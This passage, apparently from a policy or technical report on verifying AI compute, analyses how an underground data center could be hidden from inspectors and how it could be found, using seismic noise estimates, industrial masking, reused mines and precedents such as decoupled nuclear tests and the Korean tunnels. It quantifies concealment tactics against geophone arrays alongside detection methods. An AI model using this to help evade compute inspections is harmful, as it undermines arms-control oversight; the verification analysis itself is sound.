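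KAGRA's compressor may still have been quieter than those estimates. If it had put 14 µW into the rock, spread over the band from 20 to 100 Hz, the ground 35 m away would have moved at about 0.003 µm/s in each one-hertz band. That is 30 times the noise at a quiet natural site and would probably have stood out, unless other machines nearby masked it.

Di Giovanni (2026), in *Environmental noise challenges for the Einstein Telescope*, presents it as settled that KAGRA's machinery noise is local. Badaracco and colleagues were more cautious, calling their conclusions preliminary and saying the machines might simply be quiet. I think the same caution is right for a data center, because one compressor is a small sample and a large pump could be mounted differently.

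Very slow vibration can travel many kilometers through rock. Di Giovanni reports that seismometers 250 m down boreholes in Sardinia recorded a wind farm more than 17 km away when it was running near full power. The boreholes are at a candidate site for the Einstein Telescope, a planned European observatory that would lie 200 to 300 m underground. A data center has nothing as large as a wind turbine, but the result supports the view that a concealer should worry about slow machines.

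### Removing the machines

Removing a machine eliminates its vibration along every path. The best machines to remove are chillers, whose compressors can have heavy rotors, and large fans, which mounts isolate poorly. Both are becoming unnecessary in new AI data centers for reasons unrelated to concealment.

NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes the company's Rubin servers as the first to cool every component with liquid, so they contain no fans. Earlier liquid-cooled servers still used air for some parts. The coolant can enter a Rubin server at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C, so on most days it can lose its heat to outside air without a chiller. NVIDIA expects that some climates would need a chiller for perhaps 1% of the year. These are NVIDIA's claims about its own product, and Business Today (2026) repeated them in June without testing them, but the physics is straightforward.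 A limit of 45 °C would also be just high enough for a hall 1,000 m deep.

The pumps remain. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a 5 MW unit with 1,152 Rubin chips and cooling for 227 kW per rack. At 72 chips per rack, that is only 16 racks. At the reference site's 6 MW, coolant that warms by 10 °C would need to flow at about 150 liters a second. With a typical pressure loss of 3 bar, the pumps would draw about 60 kW, compared with about 1 MW for chillers removing the same heat.

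The removal of the heaviest rotors matters more to an inspector. Going from the 1 mW source to the 14 µW pump reduces ground motion about eightfold, and putting the pump on a 5 Hz mount brings the total reduction to more than 350-fold. By these estimates, a geophone even 100 m away would miss the pump's 50 Hz line, as long as the pipes were also well isolated. Standby generators would still be easier to detect during tests and power cuts.

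The data center must also release its heat. NVIDIA's design does this through outdoor dry coolers and Supermicro's through outdoor cooling towers, both of which normally have large, slow fans. If this equipment stands on soil, a given force from it puts far more power into the ground than the same force would in the hall. A concealer can avoid using this equipment by cooling with seawater or river water, as Lefdal does with its fjord, but only where there is enough water.

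Concealment also depends on the hardware. A state with H100s in air-cooled servers would have to rebuild the servers to remove their fans. Without new chips, it could still choose better-balanced rotors and run larger pumps more slowly, but this would help less than removing the fans.

### The precedent of muffled nuclear tests

In 1958 and 1959, as governments negotiated a nuclear test ban, American physicists considered whether a country could secretly break the ban by firing a bomb inside a very large cavity. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas expands before it presses on the walls, so the pressure is low enough for the rock to flex and spring back. This produces weaker seismic waves, an effect seismologists call decoupling.

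The first U.S. test of muffling a nuclear explosion in a cavity took place in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. In 1964, a 5.3-kiloton explosion called Salmon, about 830 m deep, left a roughly spherical cavity with a 17 m radius. On December 3, 1966, the project team fired a 0.38-kiloton device called Sterling inside it. *Project Sterling. Project manager's report* gives the main aim as measuring how much the cavity weakened the signal at each frequency. USGS's *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967) describes the plan to compare Sterling's signals with those from Salmon and from about two tons of chemical explosive in the same salt.

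The cavity weakened the signal about 72-fold, so Sterling's 380-ton explosion produced a signal like that of roughly 5 tons packed in salt. Later tests showed the effect at other sites. A US test in a mined cavity in volcanic rock reduced the signal by a factor of around 70 or more. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* compares Sterling with a 1976 Soviet test in a salt cavity at Azgir.

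The similar figures of 72 for Sterling and 44 for a spring mount come from different physics. The Sterling cavity works by keeping the rock from being crushed. Pumps and fans don't crush rock, so putting them in a larger hall would achieve very little.

A cavity weakens low frequencies most, whereas a spring mount removes high frequencies and leaves the low ones. The first analysis of the Sterling explosion found that the signal fell away above about 10 Hz, a quarter of the frequency that the simplest theory predicted. *Sterling revisited* found that this was a mistake caused by noise in the recordings, so the explosion kept more of its high-frequency energy than people had believed.

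A nuclear test gives seismologists only one brief signal to detect above the background, but a data center runs for months or years. An inspector who misses it on the first night can leave the sensors in place, move them closer to a shaft or wait for an isolation mount to wear out.

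## Hiding among noisy industry

A spring mount reduces the vibration that enters the rock. Masking instead relies on a noisy host site, such as a working mine, smelter or hydropower plant, to drown out the vibration or provide an innocent explanation for it.

More sensors, longer recordings or better sensor placement can often recover a signal masked by industrial noise. Better sensing alone helps less when the host site's ordinary operations could explain the signal, because the inspector also has to know something about the site, such as where its machines stand and when they run.

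### What an industrial host covers

The table uses typical engineering values for large plants, not measurements from specific plants. The heat and power entries are for the reference site's 6 MW.

| | Large underground mine | Aluminum smelter | Hydropower plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Uses 20–50 MW | Uses about 300 MW | Generates 100–1,000 MW |
| 6 MW as a share of that | 12–30% | About 2% | 0.6–6% |
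| Vibration at 10–100 Hz | Strong while crews work; pumps and main fans at other times | Fans, compressors and transformers, day and night | Pumps and transformers; turbines mostly turn more slowly |
| Traffic and waste rock | Covers both | Covers traffic only | Covers little of either once built |
| Heat | Partly covered: 6 MW warms 400 m³/s of exhaust air by about 12 °C | Covered: the plant already gives off more than 100 MW | Covered if it goes into the river: 100 m³/s of water warms by about 0.01 °C |

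A mine is the best cover for construction. A mine that moves a million tonnes of rock a year produces the reference hall's 170,000 tonnes in about two months, and people expect blasting there. A mine is a poorer cover for a running data center, because an extra 6 MW is a large part of the mine's electricity use and the mine's noise drops when the crews stop work.

A smelter can't easily stop because the metal in its cells begins to freeze after a few hours without current, so an inspector may wait a long time for a quiet period. Its heavy currents also produce strong magnetic fields, which would help mask those of a data center's transformers. But a smelter has no reason to haul out rock, so anyone hiding a data center there would have to explain or hide the digging.

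Many hydropower plants already sit in caverns inside mountains, with cold water and a grid connection. Diverting 6 MW from a 300 MW plant takes 2% of its output, about the usual uncertainty in a turbine's efficiency, so comparing the river's flow with the metered electricity might not reveal the diversion. The turbines mask vibration less well because large ones turn roughly 1 to 10 times a second, well below the 25 and 50 Hz lines of a data center's pumps, although the plant's own pumps could also produce those lines.

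No host of these kinds has an ordinary use for thousands of AI chips.

### The Korean border tunnels

North Korea used noisy surroundings to hide its tunnels under the demilitarized zone. *Tunnel Detection* (Vesecky, Nierenberg and Despain, 1980), an earlier JASON study, describes the discovery of the first three.

In November 1974 a South Korean patrol found the first tunnel after noticing a strip of unusual vegetation and later seeing steam coming out of the ground. The tunnel's roof was only about half a meter below the surface.

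The second was 50 to 100 m down in granite, and listening played a larger part in finding it. From November 1973, monitors recorded many explosions in the area and soldiers felt the ground shake. Photographs and defectors indicated roughly where to look. South Korean scientists then narrowed the position by triangulation, apparently by comparing the strength of the blasting and drilling noises at several places.

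Vesecky and colleagues add that artillery practice, fortification work and civilian mining caused several thousand explosions a month near the zone, or at least 100 a day. The artillery may have masked some tunnel blasts, and any that the instruments did record could be explained as shelling. That explanation is less convincing when the blasts keep coming from nearly the same point underground, because shells land in many places.

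Accounts of the drilling that followed disagree. Vesecky and colleagues report that South Korea planned 69 holes along a 225 m strip and broke into the tunnel in December 1974, after finishing 44 of them. According to the U.S. Army, all 69 holes missed, and American drillers hit the tunnel in March 1975 after working around the clock for 12 days. Korean War Educator, a history website, also dates the discovery to March 1975, which supports the Army's version. All 69 holes could plausibly have missed. They would have been about 3.3 m apart, and the tunnel was 2.2 m wide, so even a complete row of perfectly straight holes had about a one-in-three chance of missing it.

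A defector had reported the third tunnel, but its location was hard to identify from the south because the terrain looked different from there than from the north. On June 10, 1978, an explosion registered in an old borehole. Kim Se-kon, a geologist who worked on the search, told the Army it was apparently a faulty dynamite charge from years earlier. Even with that lead, the searchers did not dig into the tunnel until October, at a depth of about 70 m.

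Lavin and Rogers, in *North Korean Infiltration Tunnels and Clandestine Tunnel #4*, date the discovery of the fourth tunnel to December 24, 1989, 11 years after the third, and place the tunnel 145 m down in the eastern mountains. A US team used seismographs to search depths of about 30 to 150 m, then drilled. The tunnel was 2.5 to 3 km long, and Lavin and Rogers estimate that the diggers advanced about 4 m a day, so the blasting must have lasted around two years.

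Gravity measurements would have been little help there, because a tunnel of that cross-section at 145 m lowers gravity by only about 1 microgal, less than a hundredth of the effect of the reference hall at 100 m.

Nobody knows how many tunnels the searchers missed. Happer and colleagues' figure of about a dozen came from defectors. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that South Korea's defense minister said there were more than 20 when the country announced the fourth tunnel. A column in The Korea Times attributes a similar total of 22 to an alleged order for each of 11 North Korean divisions to dig two. An order doesn't prove that the tunnels were dug, and South Korea had reasons to emphasize the threat. The four tunnels found would be a third of 12 or less than a fifth of 22. FOX 13 Seattle's *Is North Korea still digging tunnels to the South?* reports that nobody has found another since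 1990.

Happer and colleagues based their warning about structures below 30 m on this campaign and on experience in Vietnam. Hundreds of people took part in the Korean search, and they lost at least one drilling rig because of the mountainous terrain. They knew that every invasion tunnel had to cross a border about 250 km long, an advantage that an inspector looking for a data center would lack, but defectors were still their best source of information.

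North Korea has claimed that the tunnels belonged to its mining industry, but that explanation was discredited once people entered them. South Korean guides say the diggers blackened the third tunnel's walls to make it look like a coal mine, but its rock is granite, which doesn't contain coal.

### Nuclear tests among mine blasts

During the test-ban discussions of the late 1950s, American analysts considered whether a country could hide a nuclear explosion where people already worked underground. A remote site would have nobody nearby to talk, but new roads and unusual traffic would make inspectors suspicious. In a busy district the extra activity would stand out less, but more local people might work out what was happening.

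A later version, known as mine masking, was to fire the device at the same moment as a large mine blast. But mines rarely set off all their explosive at once. They fire it in rows a few hundredths of a second apart, which breaks the rock more efficiently and shakes the ground much less than a single charge of the same weight. A one-kiloton nuclear explosion packed in hard rock would therefore stand out from nearly all mine blasts. Muffling the device in a cavity, with Sterling's 72-fold reduction, would make one kiloton look like about 14 tonnes, which an ordinary mine blast could cover.

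In its 2002 review of test-ban monitoring, the US National Academy of Sciences named muffling and mine masking (hiding a nuclear test among mining blasts) as the only evasion methods that needed serious attention. But it judged that a country could not be confident of hiding an explosion above 1 or 2 kilotons once the monitoring network was complete. Its second review, in 2012, called mine masking less credible than before because monitoring had improved. The test-ban treaty also asks states to voluntarily report chemical blasts of 300 tonnes or more, which gives analysts a list of the blasts that would be most useful for hiding a test.

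The comparison with nuclear explosions only partly favors someone looking for a data center. Industrial noise would have to mask a data center for far longer than an explosion, but the seismic networks that can record a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometers away cannot pick up a pump.

### How much a louder site hides

On the decibel scale that Happer and colleagues use, a loud natural site is at −40 dB, or 0.01 µm/s in a one-hertz band. To calculate how noise affects the earlier estimates, we can assume that an industrial host raises this ground speed tenfold, to −20 dB or 0.1 µm/s. That is about 30 times a geophone's own noise, so a more sensitive instrument would not help the inspector.

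A 1,000-second recording lowers the noise around a perfectly steady line to about 0.003 µm/s. If the line must be five times stronger than that noise, the detection threshold is 0.016 µm/s. With 100 geophones, the inspector can shift the recordings so that waves from one suspected point align, then average them. If the noise at each geophone is independent, averaging lowers the threshold by a factor of 10, the square root of the number of geophones, to 0.0016 µm/s. Both thresholds are about twice as high for a line that wanders over 0.025 Hz.

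The table applies these thresholds to the reference site at 300 m. The large rotor is the 1.7-tonne one that sends 1 mW into the rock, the pump rotor weighs 200 kg, and the mounts are the single-stage 5 Hz type.

| Machine | Ground speed at the surface | One geophone, steady line | 100 geophones, steady line | 100 geophones, wandering line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rotor, no mount | 0.02–0.025 µm/s | Just detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
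| Large rotor on a mount | 0.0004–0.0006 µm/s | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Pump, no mount | 0.002–0.003 µm/s | Missed | Just detectable | Narrowly missed |
| Pump on a mount | 0.00005–0.00007 µm/s | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Industrial noise alone does not reliably hide a large machine, even from one geophone, but noise combined with a vibration-isolating mount does, because their effects multiply. The signal from a mounted rotor would be three to four times too weak for even 100 geophones to detect under ideal conditions.

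Producing the assumed noise level takes a powerful source, however. Keeping ground noise at −20 dB across the whole band from 10 to 100 Hz takes about 2 watts of vibration if the source is 300 m from the sensor. At 1 km, in rock with a Q of 30, it takes roughly 100 watts, which approaches the estimate for a tunnel boring machine. The noise must be high at the sensor, and the inspector chooses where the sensor goes. A host a kilometer or two away may give little protection to a data center with geophones directly above it, so the concealer needs a host very close to the site.

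### Noise that sensors share

The tenfold gain from 100 geophones assumes that the noise at one has nothing to do with the noise at another. Wind shaking nearby grass and the geophones' own electronics roughly fit that assumption, but a rock crusher doesn't, because the same waves from it pass every sensor. If a fraction s of the noise energy is still in step after the inspector lines up the recordings, averaging N of them leaves this fraction of the noise amplitude:

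√(s + (1 − s) / N)

If s is 10%, 100 geophones reduce the noise about threefold instead of tenfold, and adding thousands more would barely help. The pump without a mount would then be undetectable, but the large rotor without one would still be well above the threshold.

However, the inspector can predict shared noise. If a crusher's waves reach one geophone a tenth of a second before another, shifting the first recording by that amount and subtracting it from the second removes much of the crusher's noise. Waves from the data center arrive with a different delay, so most of them survive. Removing 99% of the host's noise energy would bring the site back to −40 dB. A real host has many machines, and its waves scatter off faults and old workings, so I expect this method to remove much less noise at most sites.

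Rabade and colleagues relied on similar comparisons at their coal mine. *Imaging using mining machinery as a source*, which describes experiments at several other coal mines, goes further by mapping the rock. Its method compares recordings of a coal-cutting machine across many geophones to work out how long the waves took to reach each one, then uses those travel times to map the rock the waves passed through. Noise from the host site could in principle reveal the concealer's own cavity in this way, though a data hall is a small target for the method.

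A steady hum is harder to locate than a blast because it has no clear arrival time. Chai and colleagues therefore located the cooling-tower pump by the strength of its vibration. They divided the area into 1 m squares, calculated how strong the vibration from each square should be at every sensor, and chose the region that best matched the recordings. *Locating Operational Events of the Cooling Tower of a Nuclear Reactor* adds the direction of ground motion, which narrows the region further but not to a point.

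How quickly vibration weakens across the surface also gives some indication of the source's depth. Ignoring absorption, vibration from a machine 300 m down falls to half its peak about 520 m to either side, whereas vibration from a machine on the surface halves between 100 and 200 m away. A tone with a broad peak over ground where the host has no workings would be hard to explain innocently. Happer and colleagues advise surrounding the suspected source with sensors, because estimates of position, and especially depth, are much less reliable for a source outside the array.

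### Waiting for the host to stop

The simplest way to avoid the host's noise is to record when the host is quiet. If a mine's noise falls from −20 dB to −40 dB during a shift change, one geophone recording for 17 minutes performs as well as 100 geophones with independent noise would while the mine is working. Mines also stop for holidays, repairs and strikes. A treaty could let inspectors request a short pause, and a refusal would be informative.

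Listening during pauses in work is less useful when the host has an innocent explanation for the remaining noise. A mine keeps its drainage pumps and main fans running after the crews leave, to keep out water and gas, and these are the mine machines most like a data center's. The inspector would have to match each spectral line to a machine that the host can show. At Oak Ridge, the signal from a noisy pump that ran while the reactor was off disappeared from the recordings when the operators replaced the pump, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Nuclear Reactor Power Levels Can Be Monitored Using Seismic, Acoustic Data* (2022). An inspector could test for this deliberately by asking the mine to switch off its pumps one at a time and checking whether any line remains.

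The 2020 lockdowns were an unplanned test of how much a general pause in human activity helps detection. In *Global quieting of high-frequency seismic noise due to COVID-19 pandemic lockdown measures*, Lecocq, Hicks and colleagues (2020) found that the noise fell by up to 50% and stayed low for months. The quiet extended many kilometers from populated areas and hundreds of meters underground, and they suggested that it could reveal subtle underground signals that noise would normally conceal. Halving the noise doubles the distance at which a geophone can detect a given spectral line, or somewhat less once the rock's absorption is included.

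That is a modest gain compared with the tenfold drop assumed for the mine, and it was largest at surface stations in towns. Human noise also fell hundreds of meters underground during the lockdowns, so it must normally reach that depth, and inspectors cannot avoid all of it by putting sensors in boreholes.

### What the reactor studies measured

The best measured evidence that inspectors can follow machinery at a busy site comes from Oak Ridge's work on research reactors. *Monitoring Operational States of a Nuclear Reactor Using Seismoacoustic Signatures* reports 98% accuracy for the easiest task, telling whether the reactor was on or off. Accuracy was as low as 66% for the harder tasks of distinguishing five power levels between 10% and 90% and recognizing startup and shutdown. That is far better than guessing among five levels, but not good enough to show that a host's machinery is doing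 slightly more work than it should.

Those models learned from recordings that researchers had labeled with the reactor's state, but someone hiding a data center won't supply such labels. Chai, Marcillo and Maceira (2023), in *Analysis of Seismoacoustic Data for the Operational Status of Two Nuclear Reactors*, therefore had software sort unlabeled recordings into two groups, then checked the groups against the operating logs. At Oak Ridge, the groups matched the reactor's state more than 99% of the time when the software used hour-long averages. With five-minute averages, it sorted recordings from the off periods poorly.

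They repeated this at a 105 MW reactor in Idaho, using six stations within an area about 100 m across. One good station correctly identified 96.7% of the reactor's on periods and 98.7% of its off periods. No method worked at another station because of local noise, but a majority vote of all six still identified 94.8% and 99.1% correctly. This is direct evidence that several sensors can make up for one that a noisy machine has made useless.

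At the good station in Idaho, the ground was quieter between 5 and 50 Hz when the reactor was running than when it was off. An inspector who assumed that more vibration meant more activity would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the reactor was running. A data center's pumps produce their main spectral lines in the same band.

I don't think these accuracies carry over to a hidden data center. The researchers were listening to large surface machines close by, and they knew what they were listening to. The sorting method also needs recordings of the machine both on and off, and a data center that trains models around the clock may never switch off. Methods trained at one place also work poorly at others, even a short distance away. *Using machine learning to automate seismoacoustic process monitoring* (2026) tested the approach on a machine that chops nuclear fuel elements, and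 only 53–69% of the best models' detections were correct on sensors they had not trained on.

### A known place to search

A concealer who relies on industrial noise can hide only near noisy industry. If a country has 50 mines, smelters and power plants large enough to hide the reference site, 5,000 geophones would be enough to put 100 at each. Covering a single 10,000 km² province would take more than 2,500. Alternatively, one team with 100 geophones could spend a month at each site and finish in a little over four years. Countries with a large mining industry have many more candidate sites, but most small mines lack a spare 6 MW.

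A large mine or smelter also has hundreds of workers, plus contractors and drivers, and some of them would notice a tunnel they weren't allowed to enter. It routinely keeps maps of its workings, ventilation measurements, electricity bills and production figures, and any falsified versions would have to match its customers' and suppliers' records. Intacture shares a working mine without difficulty, but it doesn't need to hide from the miners.

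## Reusing mines and bunkers that already exist

A closed mine or disused bunker provides an already excavated hall without the workforce of a working mine. Reusing one avoids most of the construction work, the stage at which outsiders usually notice an underground site, but doesn't make the data center's machines any quieter.

### The digging that reuse avoids

Digging the reference hall produces about 170,000 tonnes of rock, or some 5,700 loads for a 30-tonne truck. Over two years, that is about eight loads a day, and the trucks need a road and somewhere to tip the rock. If each blast advances a tunnel by 4 m, the hall and a ramp down to 300 m take roughly 700 blasts. In *Deeply Buried Facilities* (2000), Sepp, a US Air Force officer who had worked as a weapons inspector in Iraq, argued that the only evidence of a tunneling project available from outside is the removed rock and any ventilation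 or elevator shafts. His example was 27 km of water tunnels near Boston, whose direction nobody could tell from the surface. He also reported that some states responded to the 1991 Gulf War by turning caves and abandoned mines into bunkers.

Digging can also make the ground sink. Satellite radar can measure changes of a few millimeters by comparing images from repeated passes, and Happer and colleagues included it among the methods that might work from a distance. In soft ground, the sunken volume is typically about 1% of the volume dug out. Above the reference hall, the ground would sink about 4 cm at the center if the hall were 100 m deep, and 4 or 5 mm at 300 m. Hard rock sinks perhaps a tenth as much, so this clue is fairly weak for a deep hall in granite, and reusing an existing mine or bunker avoids it completely.

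At a known mine, the inspector has to find out what is inside, and often where in the mine to look. Sepp calculated that if an inspector knows only the location of the entrance to an 8,000-foot (2.4 km) tunnel, the facility could be anywhere under about 19 km² of ground. A mine plan narrows the search area, but a large mine can have tens of kilometers of tunnels.

Most conversions still involve some heavy work, such as the blasting at Pionen. Many closed mines have also flooded since their pumps stopped. Pumping out 118,000 m³, the volume of one Chinese coal mine described below, would take about four and a half months at 10 liters a second, and longer if water kept seeping in. Iron in the discharge often stains streams orange.

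Draining a flooded hall the size of the reference site would also lower the gravity measured above it, by about 42 microgals if the hall is 100 m deep and 5 microgals if it is 300 m deep. An inspector with a gravity survey from before the draining could detect the change fairly easily at 100 m and might barely detect it at 300 m.

An abandoned mine should also be silent, so a steady spectral line that would mean little above a working mine needs an explanation above one that closed in 1975.

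### What makes a mine usable

**Roof and room shape.** In many modern coal mines the roof falls in behind the cutting machines, leaving only the access tunnels. Limestone and salt mines are much better for reuse, because miners often leave thick pillars with wide, high rooms between them. Sepp cites a study recommending chambers no more than about 12 m wide and 14 m high under 600 m of rock. Intacture's tunnels are within those limits.

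Room shape matters less for new AI hardware than for ordinary servers. About 20 liquid-cooled racks could use 6 MW, and they would form a row about 12 m long. The row would fit in an ordinary mine tunnel, although the pumps, transformers and pipes would take up much more space than the racks.

A tunnel that slopes gently up into a hillside drains without pumps. Mines below the water table need pumps for as long as they are in use, and a pump failure could flood the servers.

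Coal gives off methane, which can explode when it makes up about 5 to 15% of the air. Mines with this problem use electrical equipment that can't ignite the gas, but ordinary servers and switchgear aren't built that way. Constant ventilation can keep methane well below 5%, but it requires large fans, which are among the hardest machines to isolate for vibration.

In a salt mine, the salt draws water from the air when relative humidity exceeds about 75%, and the resulting brine corrodes metal. Some metal ores produce acid when exposed to air and water. A sealed room with filtered, dried air solves both problems, but it effectively requires constructing a second building inside the mine.

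**Access.** A loaded rack of AI servers weighs roughly 1.5 tonnes, and a transformer of suitable size weighs about 6 tonnes. Trucks can carry either down a ramp, but a narrow shaft with an old hoist might not take the transformer in one piece.

A working mine usually has several megawatts of power available, but a closed one may have none. The site must also have cold water or strong airflow to remove about 6 MW of heat.

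Bunkers pass many of these tests because their builders designed them for people and machines. They tend to be small, though.

### How many mines there are

Reliable counts of underground mines are hard to find because most totals include open pits. Feng, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of space resources characteristics and transformation paths of mine closure*, cite an estimate of more than a million closed or abandoned mines worldwide in 2018. The Conversation, a news site written by academics, reports about 500,000 in the United States and at least 10,000 in Canada. Even in Australia, a rich mining country, published estimates range from about 50,000 to more than 80,000.

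Feng and colleagues cite a 2017 forecast that 15,000 Chinese coal mines would have closed by 2030, leaving 9 billion m³ of underground space, enough for more than 140,000 reference sites. That averages 600,000 m³ per mine, but the one mine they measured, Zhujiahe in Shaanxi province, had 118,000 m³. Zhujiahe may just be small, but the national figure could also include unusable space. Zhujiahe has nearly twice the reference site's volume, but the space consists of shafts, tunnels and small chambers. By the paper's formula, an arched tunnel 4 m wide with side walls 1.6 m high has a cross-section of about 13 m², so 118,000 m³ would be more than 9 km of such tunnel. The team compared several uses for the mine and chose an underground mining museum.

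The United States is a useful example because it publishes counts of its working mines. CDC's *Number of active mines by sector and year, 1983* lists 12,616 for 2023, including 6,198 that dig sand and gravel, almost entirely from the surface. The CDC counts don't separate underground mines from the rest, so the table assumes that 20% of the 994 coal mines, 30% of the 271 metal mines, 5% of the 867 nonmetal mines and 2.5% of the 4,286 stone quarries and mines are underground. The required volume is 16,000 m³, about a quarter of the reference site's, because a purpose-built AI site could be that small.

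| Test | Working mines: assumed share passing | Working mines left | Abandoned mines: assumed share passing | Abandoned mines left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting count | | 12,616 | | 500,000 |
| Underground, and people can still get in | 3.4% | 430 | 10% | 50,000 |
| At least 16,000 m³ in usable rooms | 60% | 258 | 3% | 1,500 |
| Sound roof; dry or easily drained | 80% | 206 | 20% | 300 |
| No explosive gas or corrosive dust | 50% | 103 | 60% | 180 |
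| Entrance large enough for transformers | 90% | 93 | 60% | 108 |
| 6 MW of power within reach | 90% | 84 | 40% | 43 |
| Somewhere to send the heat | 70% | 59 | 60% | 26 |

About 85 of more than 500,000 mines remain after the tests. This estimate is very sensitive to the assumed shares because small errors in them multiply. If every share in the abandoned column were one and a half times as high, about 440 abandoned mines would remain instead of 26. If every share were lower by the same factor, one or two would remain. The table also treats the tests as independent, which probably makes the estimate too low, because a dry limestone mine with a sound roof is also likely to have large rooms and no methane.

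A government can also pay to fix problems that would deter a company. If it is willing to bolt the roof and run pumps for years, a mine no longer has to be sound and dry already, and the number of abandoned mines that pass the screening rises from 26 to about 130. The screening is still useful to an inspector, because even several hundred sites are few enough to visit. But it requires a description of each mine, which a national total doesn't provide.

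### German factories in mines and tunnels, 1943–45

Germany began moving arms production underground on a large scale in 1943 to protect it from bombing. A salt mine at Tarthun, near Magdeburg, held an assembly line for He 162 jet fighters. The largest and best-known plant was Mittelwerk, which built V-2 rockets inside the Kohnstein, a hill near Nordhausen in central Germany.

Miners had been extracting anhydrite, a mineral used by the chemical industry, from the Kohnstein since 1917. In the 1930s a state-owned company began turning the workings into a fuel and chemical store, with two parallel main tunnels each nearly 2 km long and dozens of halls between them. British bombers attacked the rocket center at Peenemünde on the night of August 17, 1943, and the first concentration camp prisoners arrived at the Kohnstein on August 28. They had to finish one of the main tunnels. The first rockets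 left the plant around the beginning of January 1944, about four months after the prisoners arrived.

This speed depended on forced labor in terrible conditions. About 60,000 prisoners passed through the Mittelbau-Dora camp system that served the plant and other projects nearby, and about 20,000 of them died. The plant built between 5,000 and 6,000 V-2s before American troops reached it in April 1945.

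Allied intelligence identified the plant in 1944, but the Allies never bombed the tunnels. The case suggests that using an existing cavity saves a great deal of time. It is weaker evidence about secrecy, because Germany mainly needed the rock to stop bombs, and the plant could keep working after the Allies located it. A hidden data center would fail at its purpose once inspectors knew about it, although it would need far fewer people and deliveries than a rocket factory.

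### Fordow

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, is a closer match because Iran was under inspection while it built the plant. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the plant on September 21, 2009. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they already knew about it. IAEA inspectors first visited in late October and found construction well advanced but no centrifuges installed.

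Accounts differ on whether Iran dug Fordow's tunnels for enrichment or reused tunnels meant for something else. Iran said that the area was originally set aside for emergency shelters and that its atomic energy organization took it over in the second half of 2007. Commercial satellite images held by the IAEA showed construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. Documents that Israel took from an Iranian archive in 2018 indicate that Iran intended the tunnels for uranium enrichment from the start, as part of a weapons program. On either account, the tunneling began years before 2007. Nothing suggests that the site was an old mine, so it is best described as a plant finished inside tunnels that the same state had started earlier.

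Western intelligence agencies found Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow before Iran declared it, and geophysics is not known to have helped. American officials said that they had watched the site for several years before concluding in 2009 that it was an enrichment plant. Satellites could see the tunneling, so most of the delay came from working out what the tunnels were for, which is the same problem that a reused mine presents.

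Fordow's later history supports the case for giving inspectors regular access. During an unannounced inspection in January 2023, the IAEA found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without declaring it. Samples taken at the time contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. The inspectors could recognize the change because they already knew how the plant was supposed to be set up.

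### Lawful data centers move underground

Between October 8 and 18, 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers owned by the internet company Yandex, one owned by VK and another that Sberbank was building. The government guidelines that followed divide data centers into three classes by importance and cover underground siting, camouflage and defenses against drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*. In November, Russia's digital development minister said he would rather see data centers go underground than abroad and that projects were already under way, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Центры обработки данных лучше размещать под землей*.

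The most concrete plan comes from Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecoms company. According to Ведомости's *«Ростелеком» займется строительством подземных дата-центров* (2026), it is negotiating with the mining company Norilsk Nickel over an underground data center. The report relies on unnamed sources, and neither company has announced a site. Inc. Russia adds that Norilsk Nickel has its own power stations, spare capacity and experience of working underground, so it could supply several things an abandoned mine usually lacks.

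*Дата-центры под землёй и поля сверху* (Мождженская, 2026) reports a proposal by Ilya Seredyuk, governor of the Kemerovo region, to build data centers in old open coal pits. He stresses that he does not mean mines. The design is a nine-story concrete building set into a worked-out pit and covered with a roof and farmland. The plan has no site, date or budget. Inspectors could find such a building much more easily than a data center in a deep mine, because satellites could observe the whole construction and the top floor would be only a few meters below the ground.

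Inc. Russia also gives the best cost estimate. A surface data center in Russia costs 1.2 to 1.3 billion rubles per megawatt of computing load, and Denis Patrikeev, a consultant at iKS-Consulting, estimates that a comparable underground one costs 30–40% more. The extra money pays for supporting and waterproofing the rock, ventilation, gas monitoring, fire safety and lifting equipment. For 6 MW, the extra cost would be 2.2 to 3.1 billion rubles, or about $27–39 million at an assumed 80 rubles to the dollar. That is less than a third of the $140 million estimated earlier for the reference site's H100s, so it wouldn't deter a government that already had the chips. The percentage is one consultant's judgment, and the cost would vary with how much of the structure already existed.

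However, it might deter companies. Patrikeev estimates that protective structures add only 5–10% to the cost of a surface data center. Another expert quoted by Inc. Russia expects only about 5 to 10 underground sites in Russia by 2031, each of 5 to 10 MW, which is close to the size of the reference site.

Vodafone Ukraine presented its own plan for an underground data center at the 2026 Ukraine Recovery Conference. GSMinfo reports that the center would have backup power, cooling and communications, and would connect to a planned cable under the Black Sea. The report gives no location or capacity and doesn't mention an existing mine or bunker.

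Norway has been converting military sites for longer. DLA Piper's *Military to Market* (2026), a law firm's guide for investors, describes a data center in a former NATO ammunition store inside a mountain at Rennesøy. NATO left in 1997, the municipality took ownership and later leased the halls to Green Mountain, and the data center opened in 2013. It cools its six halls with water from 100 m down in the fjord. The municipality first had to rezone the land and commission an environmental assessment. A lawful conversion in Norway therefore leaves records of ownership, planning and environmental review that an inspector could check before visiting the site.

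As these projects become more common, an inspector can infer less from finding a data center underground. Suppose a country has one hidden underground data center and one lawful one that looks the same from outside. An inspector who detects one of them at random has a 50% chance of finding the hidden one. With ten lawful sites, the chance falls to about 9%. If the country declares all its lawful sites, inspectors can ignore those, and any other underground data center they find is as suspicious as it was before these projects became common.

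Drone attacks make declarations harder to get. TechRadar's *Russia considers turning exhausted coal mines into data centers* repeats a report that Yandex had obscured four of its cloud data centers on its own maps. A list of underground data centers would greatly help an enemy choose targets, so even a government with nothing to hide could refuse to supply one. Arms control has dealt with a similar problem. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their missile silos under the 1991 START treaty, though each knew the other already had good satellite images of them.

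### A register of large cavities

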